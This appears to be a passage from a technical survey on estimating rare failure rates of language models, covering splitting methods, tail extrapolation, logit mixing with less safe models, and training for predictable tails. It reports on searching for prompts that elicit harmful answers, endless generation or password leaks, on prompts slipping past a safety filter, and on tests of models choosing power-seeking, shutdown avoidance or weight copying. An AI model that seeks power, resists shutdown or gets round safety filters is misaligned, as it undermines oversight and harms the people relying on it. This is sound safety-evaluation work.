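Several fields developed their own versions of splitting. Huber and Kim introduced the weighted ensemble method in 1996 to simulate how protein molecules meet in a liquid. Au and Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 for engineers who wanted the failure probability of a structure with many uncertain inputs. Allen, Warren and ten Wolde introduced forward flux sampling in 2005 to study how often biochemical networks switch from one stable state to another. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007, chooses the levels during the simulation because good ones are hard to guess beforehand.

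| Method | What it copies | When | How it accounts for the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | Runs or states with the highest scores | Each time it discards the lowest-scoring ones | Multiplies the fractions that survive each round |
| Subset simulation | Inputs with the highest-scoring outcomes, which it then alters at random | After each batch, usually for the top 10% | Multiplies the fractions it keeps |
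| Forward flux sampling | States of the system at the moment they cross a level | When a run reaches a level fixed in advance | Multiplies the rate of leaving the safe mode by the fractions that reach each next level before returning |
| Weighted ensemble | Partial runs from groups with few members | At fixed times | Gives each copy a share of its group's weight and adds up the weights of the failures |

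Forward flux sampling yields a rate per unit of time, which suits systems that run indefinitely. Subset simulation, adaptive multilevel splitting and the weighted ensemble method usually yield a probability per run or per input. Subset simulation has a small bias because each batch both sets the next level and supplies the starting points for it, but this bias shrinks as the batches grow. The weighted ensemble method and the ideal form of adaptive multilevel splitting are unbiased.

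The weighted ensemble method is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose eight partial answers each have a weight of 1/8, and at a checkpoint seven look harmless and one looks risky. The method draws four copies from each group. The harmless group had a total weight of 7/8, so each of its copies gets 7/32, and each risky copy gets 1/32. The weights still add up to 1. If one risky copy ends in failure and no other copy does, the estimated failure rate is 1/32.

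Liu and colleagues prove that this is unbiased for language models by tracking the sum, over all partial answers, of weight times committor (the probability of ending in failure). At the start there is only the prompt, so the sum equals the failure rate p. Generating more text doesn't change the sum's expected value, because a partial answer's committor is the average of the committors of its possible continuations. Copying doesn't change it either. Each of the n copies drawn from a group with total weight W is a copy of member i with probability wᵢ/W and gets weight W/n, so member i's expected total weight remains n × (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) = wᵢ. At the end, every committor is 0 or 1 and the sum is the estimate, so the estimate's expected value is p.

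The proof doesn't depend on how the tester forms the groups. They can be random, and the tester can even change the grouping rule midway, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far. A bad grouping can't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate too erratic to use.

### When the score points the wrong way

For example, an agent might delete a customer's database once in a million runs, and a tester might score its progress by counting the risky commands it has used so far. Some runs use dozens of these commands, but only in a sandbox, where they can do no damage. These runs score highest, although their committor is practically zero. The real failures happen when the agent runs an ordinary clean-up script with the wrong folder name, and these runs score low until the last command. Splitting will therefore copy the sandbox runs repeatedly and discard the runs that might have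 failed.

A first batch of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of containing a deletion. If it contains none and the sandbox runs never fail, the estimate will be zero. If it contains one, the failing run jumps past all the levels at once, and the estimate is about one in a thousand, a thousand times too high. The two cases average out to the correct rate, but the tester would have learned more by spending the same computing time on direct sampling. If some deletions also happened through risky commands, the estimate would usually look stable but include only those deletions, much like an importance sampling estimate that misses a path.

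If the progress score were the committor, all runs at the same level would have the same chance of failing, and it wouldn't matter which of them got copied. Liu and colleagues make this precise for the weighted ensemble method. The variance that one round of copying adds to the estimate is

Σ W²V/n

where the sum runs over the groups, W is a group's total weight, n is its number of copies, and V is the variance of the committor within the group. If every member of a group has the same committor, copying adds no variance at all. The score therefore doesn't have to predict the failure probability. It only has to put partial answers with similar probabilities together. (Even perfect groups leave the variance that comes from generating the text between checkpoints.)

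Grouping partial answers can make the estimate worse if the groups don't differ in their chance of failing. Suppose the tester picks out 10% of the partial answers at random and gives this group as many copies as the other 90%. The larger group then has only half of the copies to represent 90% of the probability, and by Liu and colleagues' formula, that checkpoint's contribution to the variance rises by 64%. When every group gets the same number of copies, doubling the number of groups helps only if the weighted differences within them fall by more than half.

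### From images to activations

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) used multilevel splitting to estimate the proportion of inputs that make a neural network violate a stated property. This proportion shows how serious the problem is, whereas formal verification tries to prove that no allowed input violates the property and leaves the network unverified if one does. Their method agreed with formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks. When it found no violation, however, the result was a statistical estimate and did not prove that none existed.

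Splitting has been applied to image classifiers, whose inputs can change by tiny amounts. Each copied image was altered in small random steps, so the copies spread out without falling below the current level. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, and replacing one word can change the meaning completely.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids this problem by splitting activations instead of text. It uses Wu and Hilton's setting, in which the model runs at temperature 0 and fails when it outputs a particular next token. Its method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts from the activations just before the model's output layer. The progress score is the logit of the target token minus the highest logit of any other token, so the failure occurs when the score reaches zero.

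GA-AMLS fits a probability distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. In each round, it discards the activations with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the others. It then moves the copies in small random steps biased towards typical activations, rejecting any step that would bring the score below the current level. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round.

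That estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tails, where accuracy matters here. The sampler can also reach activations that no text would produce. The paper attributes some severe underestimates, mostly for inputs made of hexadecimal characters, to the shape of the fitted distribution rather than to taking too few random steps.

### Deciding which errors are worse

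Comparing GA-AMLS with other methods required a new scoring rule, because some of those methods often return zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Instead of adjusting the estimates first, as Wu and Hilton did, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* changes the loss. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

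The integral runs from the true rate to the estimate and adds up the distance from the true rate, with more weight on points near zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error produce about the same loss at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96. At α = 2 the rule becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. At α = 0, without the factor in front, the loss is proportional to squared error. The loss is a proper scoring rule for any α.

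The choice of ε matters because it affects the loss for an estimate of zero. With the value that the paper uses at α = 1.5, this loss is about 30 when the true rate is 10^-9 and about 3,400 when it is 10^-5. A few zero estimates at the higher rates can therefore dominate a method's average loss.

The ranking of the methods depends on α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations, systematically overestimates, most severely for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS estimates are centred closer to the true rates but vary more from token to token. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, because that setting penalises overestimates lightly. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might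 reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but it may not overestimate the rate of a different failure.

Error in the reference rates limits how finely the methods can be compared. At a rate of 10^-9, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, so the reference rate has an error of roughly 48%. The differences between estimates for different tokens are much larger than that, so they don't come mainly from the references. All the results concern single tokens and models of at most four layers.

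### Prompts that make a model write forever

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied a failure that can be detected without a grader. Some prompts make a model generate text until it reaches a limit, at great expense to whoever runs it. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it reached 20,000 tokens or, in a separate test, if it consisted almost entirely of repeated phrases. Their method, RareTrap, applies subset simulation to prompts and needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial services.

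RareTrap represents each prompt as 200 random numbers so that it can make small changes to the text. It converts these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, where every token has a position. It then picks the nearest token to each point, so a small change in the numbers may replace only a few tokens. The method doesn't require the resulting prompts to be grammatical.

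RareTrap first sends 200 prompts to the model. If at least 20 cause a failure, it reports the observed rate and stops. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and randomly alters these to make 900 new prompts. It accepts an altered prompt only if the answer is still longer than the current threshold, and otherwise counts the old prompt again. The random changes are essential because the open-weight models ran at temperature 0, so an exact copy of a prompt would produce the same answer.

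With OLMo-3-7B used as its own surrogate, the top 10% of answers had at least 479 tokens. Among prompts whose answers reached that length, the top 10% of answers had at least 992 tokens. Among prompts whose answers reached 992 tokens, 38.5% of answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%, based on 2,800 answers.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both failures, each with two surrogates, and found a positive failure rate in all 40 cases. In 16 of them, the first 200 prompts were enough and RareTrap did no splitting. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, nearly always by using the whole token budget on hidden reasoning and returning no visible text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the rate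 was about 0.03%. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of Claude's initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth level, because splitting selected for prompts that got through. These two models sampled their answers randomly, so their failure rates reflect randomness in the answers as well as the prompts.

Switching the surrogate changes which prompts are likely and therefore changes the failure rate. The table gives the estimated share of prompts whose answers are at least 20,000 tokens long.

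| Model | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the surrogate lowered the estimate for Nemotron Nano 9B by a factor of 59 but made little difference for Qwen3-14B, which has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B. Neither surrogate consistently gave higher rates. Eshra and colleagues present the prompts as a way to compare models, not as a representation of real use. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open-weight models, the rates for long answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

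In all four configurations tested, RareTrap's average estimate over five repeats was within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from direct sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of rates covered by these checks. Direct sampling with a larger budget could estimate even the lowest of RareTrap's estimated rates, about 2 in 10,000. Subset simulation could estimate the rates of much rarer failures, but nobody has yet shown that those estimates remain accurate on language models.

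### Copying half-written answers

GA-AMLS and RareTrap split inputs or the activations those inputs produce. Liu and colleagues instead split the model's answers, which suits cases where the prompt is fixed and a sampled answer is occasionally harmful. Their version of the weighted ensemble method pauses all the partial answers after a set number of tokens, groups them, copies some, drops others and lets the unmodified model continue.

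The grader's own score for the text so far is the obvious progress score, but it is a poor guide early in an answer because there is usually nothing harmful in the text yet. Some beginnings are still far more likely than others to turn harmful, so Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the similarity of the model's activations, then switch to the grader's score at a later checkpoint. Neither step requires any training.

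Liu and colleagues' test with the rarest failures used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model had to continue a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and a continuation was a failure if a classifier rated it as toxic enough. Direct sampling of about a million continuations gave a reference failure rate of 1.24 × 10^-5. Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues and with one that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues proposed in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. This last method trains functions to estimate how promising a partial text is and uses them to decide which texts to continue. Every method had a budget of 14,336 samples, including any used for training, and Liu and colleagues repeated each test with 40 random seeds.

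| Method | Average estimate (× 10^-5) | Standard deviation between repeats (× 10^-5) | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, last-layer activations, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, third-layer activations of the newest token, then toxicity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
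| Zhao and colleagues | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |

An efficiency of 2 means that direct sampling would need twice as many samples for the same variance. Liu and colleagues report efficiency only for their own method, and the last two values follow from the same comparison of variances. These values suggest that neither of the other two methods saved enough samples here to make up for those used in training, which were 10,240 of the 14,336. Both might do better with more samples or better settings.

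The number of samples needed depended heavily on the progress score. Compared with direct sampling, the best grouping needed roughly half as many samples and the worst needed more than five times as many. Even in the best case, the standard deviation was 1.6 times the average, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The method estimated zero in about 3% of the repeats, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would find no failure about 84% of the time.

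Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimates of their better versions were within 1% to 4% of the reference rate. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference rate is itself based on only about 13 failures and has an error of roughly 28%.

They then gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The three requests in their main comparison had reference failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and each method had 1,024 samples. When it combined activations with the grader's score, the weighted ensemble method came closer to the reference rate than both rivals on all three requests. But 1,024 direct samples would produce about 27 failures for the first request and 39 for the second. The resulting estimates would have expected standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.52 and 0.76 for the weighted ensemble method over five repeats. The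 method appeared to beat direct sampling only on the rarest of the three, at 0.07 points against 0.16, and five repeats are too few to be sure.

A more distinctive advantage of the weighted ensemble method is that its samples can still be used if the definition of a failure changes later. For another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. When they rescored the same texts, the weighted ensemble method gave estimates between 2.85 and 3.30 × 10^-4. The other two methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 × 10^-4, because they had concentrated on texts that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble method's weights remain valid for any definition because every text comes from the unmodified model. This is useful when a developer revises its safety rules or discovers that the grader was too lenient.

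### Copying an agent in the middle of its work

None of these studies split the run of an agent, although splitting was invented for long runs that reach a failure in several steps. For a single answer, the text so far is the complete state and is trivial to copy. An agent's state is harder to copy because it also includes the files the agent has changed, the programs it has started, its open connections and any information other people or systems have received from it.

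To copy a run at step 50, the tester has to save all of this and restore it separately for each copy. The tester can usually save a virtual machine's disk and memory, but can't roll back an email that has reached a real recipient or a package on a public website. The tester therefore has to simulate the outside world and save the simulation too. If a language model plays the user, each copy needs its own version of the conversation. Runs in a test with live internet access, like AISI's, couldn't be copied this way.

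Incomplete copying can distort the estimate without any visible error. If two copies share a database and one deletes a table, the other may fail because of something that didn't happen in its own run. A restored login might have expired, so copies fail to connect where the original would have succeeded. A simple check is to save and restore some runs, without selecting or copying any, and compare their failure rate with that of uninterrupted runs.

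The copies also have to diverge. If the software restores the random number generator's state along with everything else, all ten copies will repeat the same steps, so each needs a new random seed. At temperature 0 with predictable tools, the copies will be identical even with new seeds, so ten provide no more information than one. The tester could then alter the inputs at random, as RareTrap does, but the result would be a failure rate over inputs.

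Even with random sampling, the event that decides the outcome may come too early for splitting a run to help. The request alone determines whether the brittle booking assistant fails, so copying its partial answers can't help. Splitting over requests can help if some score shows which requests are close to the bad one. Splitting an agent's run works best when failure requires several separate unlikely events, such as finding a password, deciding to use it and then overlooking a warning, and when enough randomness remains after each event for the copies to take different paths.

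## Can a rare rate be extrapolated from behaviour that is common enough to observe?

Importance sampling and splitting give a positive estimate only after they have produced at least one failure. Extrapolation can give one without a failure, because it extends a trend from something easier to measure. The trend can be a function of the number of queries, or of the distance from a less safe model that fails often.

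### From the worst of a thousand queries to the worst of a million

Jones and colleagues make their forecasts from each query's elicitation probability p. They want to know Q(n), the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, because this is roughly how dangerous the worst of n queries will be. With 1,000 test queries, a tester can read Q(100) off the data, since about ten queries exceed it. Q(100,000) has to come from a trend. (The forecast that Angell and colleagues made for new queries stops at the worst query they had tested.)

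Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a shape for the trend. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled. If the distribution of this maximum converges as the number of draws grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. Distributions whose tails shrink like a power of the value lead to the Fréchet family, many with a hard upper limit lead to the Weibull family, and many others, including the normal and exponential, lead to the Gumbel family.

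A value from a Gumbel distribution exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β), and μ and β set the location and spread. For large x, ε is small and this probability is close to ε. The logarithm of the probability is then close to −(x − μ)/β, which is linear in x.

Elicitation probabilities can't follow such a line directly because they stop at 1. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

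ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for p = 10^-6, −2.22 for p = 10^-4 and 0.37 for p = 0.5, and it rises without limit as p approaches 1. They assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Part of their reason is an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power spent. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar law. The analogy is only suggestive, and the case for the line rests mostly on how well it predicts.

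If the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line in ψ, then the score that one query in n exceeds is a straight line in log n:

ψ(n) = c + s log n

Undoing the two logarithms in the score gives

−log Q(n) = e^(−c) × n^(−s)

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^s. Suppose the top query in 100 has p = 10^-6 and the top query in 1,000 has p = 10^-4. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its value. Extrapolating along the line multiplies −log p by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

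| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 10^-6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 10^-4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.002 | Line |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 0.017 | Line |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 0.065 | Line |

A straight line through log p itself would not work here, because it would give p = 1 at one query in 100,000 and an impossible p = 100 at one in a million.

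The forecast depends heavily on the few points at the top of the data. If the top query in 1,000 had p = 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.0003. The tail may also bend, because the normal distribution leads to the Gumbel family but its tail straightens only slowly. Normally distributed scores that pass through the same two measured points would give 0.007 at one in 100,000. A wrong assumption about the tail can cause errors in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports, for example, that when testers extrapolate from a model's activations, outliers lead mainly to overestimates for rare events.

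### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the target model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

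They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. Ordinary queries largely determine that fit. A log error of 1 means an error of a factor of ten.

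| What they forecast | Average log error, line | Average log error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

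An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually accurate to within a factor of ten but sometimes misses by too much to be useful, and the forecasts have no error bars to distinguish the two cases.

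Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The 72% figure also includes forecasts from as few as 100 queries. Increasing the evaluation from 100 queries to 1,000 lowered the average log error by 0.68, but it barely helped the log-normal fit.

For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The straight-line fit was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains part of this tendency. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply. Even when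 the tail is perfectly straight, the worst score forecast for 100 times as many queries is, on average, as high as the worst score to expect from 460 times as many.

A user who wants dangerous instructions would accept any wording, not just the one fixed sentence whose probability is convenient to forecast. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a keyword. The average log error for the worst of up to 10,000 queries was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when they reused the worst query from the evaluation. In cases where no evaluation query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but a later one did, the extrapolation predicted the crossing 75% of the time. However, these probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers. At p = 10^-6, sampling each query often enough would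 take far more computation than the extrapolation saves, unless importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed.

### Would the model choose power?

The last two rows of the table come from a test with no attackers. Developers often specialize a model with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "you are an assistant for legal questions", and some of these prompts may accidentally push the model towards bad choices. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and combined them with 41 two-option questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. In one question, the model had to choose between analysing a government agency's existing policies and writing new ones. The elicitation probability is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned option.

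The average log error of 0.06 for the worst system prompt corresponds to a factor of only 1.15. The error is small partly because the highest probabilities on a two-option question are often already close to 1, which leaves little room for error. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option more likely than the other, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions instead of using one, the two methods did about equally well.

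Jones and colleagues point out that the questions are few and synthetic, and that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does in an open-ended task. For example, an agent that chooses the answer accepting a shutdown might still resist a real one. The experiment shows that the tail of one easily measured tendency was fairly regular, but it does not establish how often an agent will seize power.

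The deployment set in these experiments was at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, since that requires extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude, and no one has checked the method beyond about three.

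### Mixing in a less safe model

*Logit Path Extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. It requires a less safe variant of the model under test. Before each token, the software computes the logits of both and mixes them:

mixed logits = (1 − w) × original logits + w × less safe logits

The mixed model is the original model at w = 0 and the less safe one at w = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of w where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against w, and extends the line to w = 0. If the mixed model fails 10% of the time at w = 0.6 and 1% of the time at w = 0.4, each decrease of 0.2 in w divides the rate by ten, and the line gives 0.01% for the original model.

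The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a variant without the internal direction associated with refusal, using 200 harmful requests. The first step was to sample ten answers from each of a series of mixtures of the two models to find one that complied about half the time. The mixture was then moved back towards the original model, with up to 100 answers sampled at each step, until it produced no compliant answers.

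They report that direct sampling needs up to 30 times as many answers. In their test, they took the requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 answers, and checked how well each method separated those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those that produced none. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would separate the requests just as well, so the figure of 30 is not evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version in that comparison drew entire answers from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

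The log odds between two tokens change by the same amount for every step in w, so if a failure depends on one unlikely token, its log probability follows a nearly straight line while the probability is small. The line has to bend as the rate approaches 100%, which is why the developers left out mixtures that complied more than half the time. This argument does not hold for whole answers, because the failure rate adds up many answers, each with its own slope, and the software rescales the probabilities at every token. The developers report the straight line as an observation on these requests and warn that it may not appear elsewhere. The other limitation they name is that the method needs a variant that fails more often.

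Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a similar idea on the rates themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, so the less safe model was the original or an earlier stage of the fine-tuning. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through how long the comparison takes, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. To make such failures common, they reversed the change fine-tuning had made to the log-probabilities and then went further in the same direction.

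They don't need several mixtures to find the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is an average over failing answers of how fast each one's log probability changes. For one answer, that is

Σ (dₜ − average of d over all possible tokens at position t)

where dₜ is the log probability of the answer's token at position t under the less safe model minus its log probability under the fine-tuned one. Both models' token probabilities are already available from generating the answer. One batch of 1,024 graded answers therefore gives both a failure rate and a slope. To decide how strongly to amplify, they use ungraded answers and measure how far the amplified model has drifted from the original. The drift tends to level off once nearly all answers fail, and they measure below that point.

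Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates down to a few in 100,000. That is much stronger evidence than a good ranking. But it comes from one model, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and an automatic test could decide whether each answer failed. Reichherzer and colleagues agree that whether the line is straight is an empirical question.

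### Failures that amplification doesn't amplify

Suppose the original model in the earlier example also fails in a second way, in 0.1% of answers, and that mixing in the less safe model doesn't change this rate. The tester now measures 1.1% at w = 0.4 and 10.1% at w = 0.6. The line through these points gives 0.013% at w = 0, but the true rate is 0.11%, more than eight times higher. The two measurements look normal, so they give the tester no warning of this error. Importance sampling can miss a path to failure in the same way, but here the weight of the missed failures doesn't matter and only the slope is wrong.

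Reichherzer and colleagues can show how often this happens in practice, at least for code. For 12 targets in which the model wrote a whole function, they checked what share of the failures from direct sampling had also appeared, as the same program, among the amplified failures. They then compared extrapolation with importance sampling on the same batch. Five of the targets show the range:

| Failure rate, direct sampling | Share also seen under amplification | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate |
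|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the first two rows, the extrapolated rate was about right even though the amplified model produced none of the programs with which the real model failed. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in the other. The direct rate in the second row rests on only five failures. Apparently the two models' programs differed in wording, but fine-tuning affected them in much the same way, so the slope still applied. In the third row it did not, and the extrapolated rate was eight times too low. A tester facing a new failure can't tell these cases apart, because the share in the second column is known only after direct sampling.

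### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that a developer could change a model to make the tail of its scores easier to extrapolate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small subset that stands in for the evaluation and a large subset that stands in for deployment. They fit the line of Jones and colleagues to the small subset, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

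The main test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B holds a password and must never reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk of every prompt without regard to the forecast, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the two kinds of training improved the forecast by factors of 14 and 15.

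A model with a more predictable tail is not necessarily safer, since one that reveals the password to everyone is also very predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum saw something similar when they trained with a fixed split and no safeguard. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak on held-out prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks every adjustment that would make a prompt's score riskier. With this safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as under ordinary safety training.

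So the safeguard produced the safety, and probably much of the improvement in the forecast, because the line tends to make smaller errors when all the risks are smaller and closer together. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a harder version of the game by restoring the original spread of the scores before measuring the error. The main method's large improvement then disappeared, and its squared error was about five times that of the untrained model. A gentler variant, which keeps the scores near their original values, comes closest to the aim in the paper's title, but its gain is modest. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the same correction, and lowered the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude.

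Training a model against a score can also make the score less reliable. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none. On real user prompts, however, their first attempts at training ruined the model's replies, and they had to change where they applied the penalty for altering the model. All of this training also requires examples of the rare attack. It can bring a known kind of failure closer to the line, but developers can't include a kind they don't know exists.

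### A cause that leaves no trace in the visible tail

Suppose the model from the first table has one added fault. One query in 100,000 contains an unusual file format, and the model fails on half of these. It behaves as before on all other queries.

An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such file. The scores are then the same as they would be without the fault, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the faulty model from the sound one. The line still gives a failure probability of 0.017 for the worst query in 100,000, when the true value is about 0.5. Over a million queries, with one answer each, the line predicts about 1.3 failures, and the file format adds five more. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of including even one such file, and extrapolation doesn't reduce that number.

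Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a share ε of queries belongs to the hidden kind, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among N later ones is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a kind of query makes up between one in 10,000 and one in 400 million of all queries, there is a more than 90% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appear among a billion in use. The further the extrapolation, the wider the range of kinds that a test can miss. Fitting the extrapolated line to more points, correcting its average bias or replacing it with a more flexible curve does not help, because the sample contains no information about the kinds it missed.

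The favourable results of Jones and colleagues are little evidence about this danger, because all 100,000 queries for each substance came from the same instruction to the same model. The evaluation therefore probably contained most of the kinds of query that appeared later. Queries from real users vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low. Either a hidden kind of prompt or a single tail heavier than the line implies would make the forecasts too low.

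Defenders of extrapolation can reply that completely hidden causes may be uncommon. The file-format fault is hidden only because queries without that format are unaffected. Most known ways of getting harmful answers are gradual, in that a slightly different wording makes the answer slightly more likely, and a rise from 10^-6 to 10^-4 can be visible in elicitation probabilities long before anyone sees a failure. The first two rows of the table on code also support this reply, since failures that the tester never saw still had a rate close to the line.

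They can also say that the alternatives have weaknesses too. Direct sampling on the same 1,000 queries would miss both the file format and the visible tail. Jones and colleagues make this point about searching for failures with an optimizer, which may search in the wrong place or find inputs so odd that no user would send them. They suggest combining methods that rest on different assumptions.

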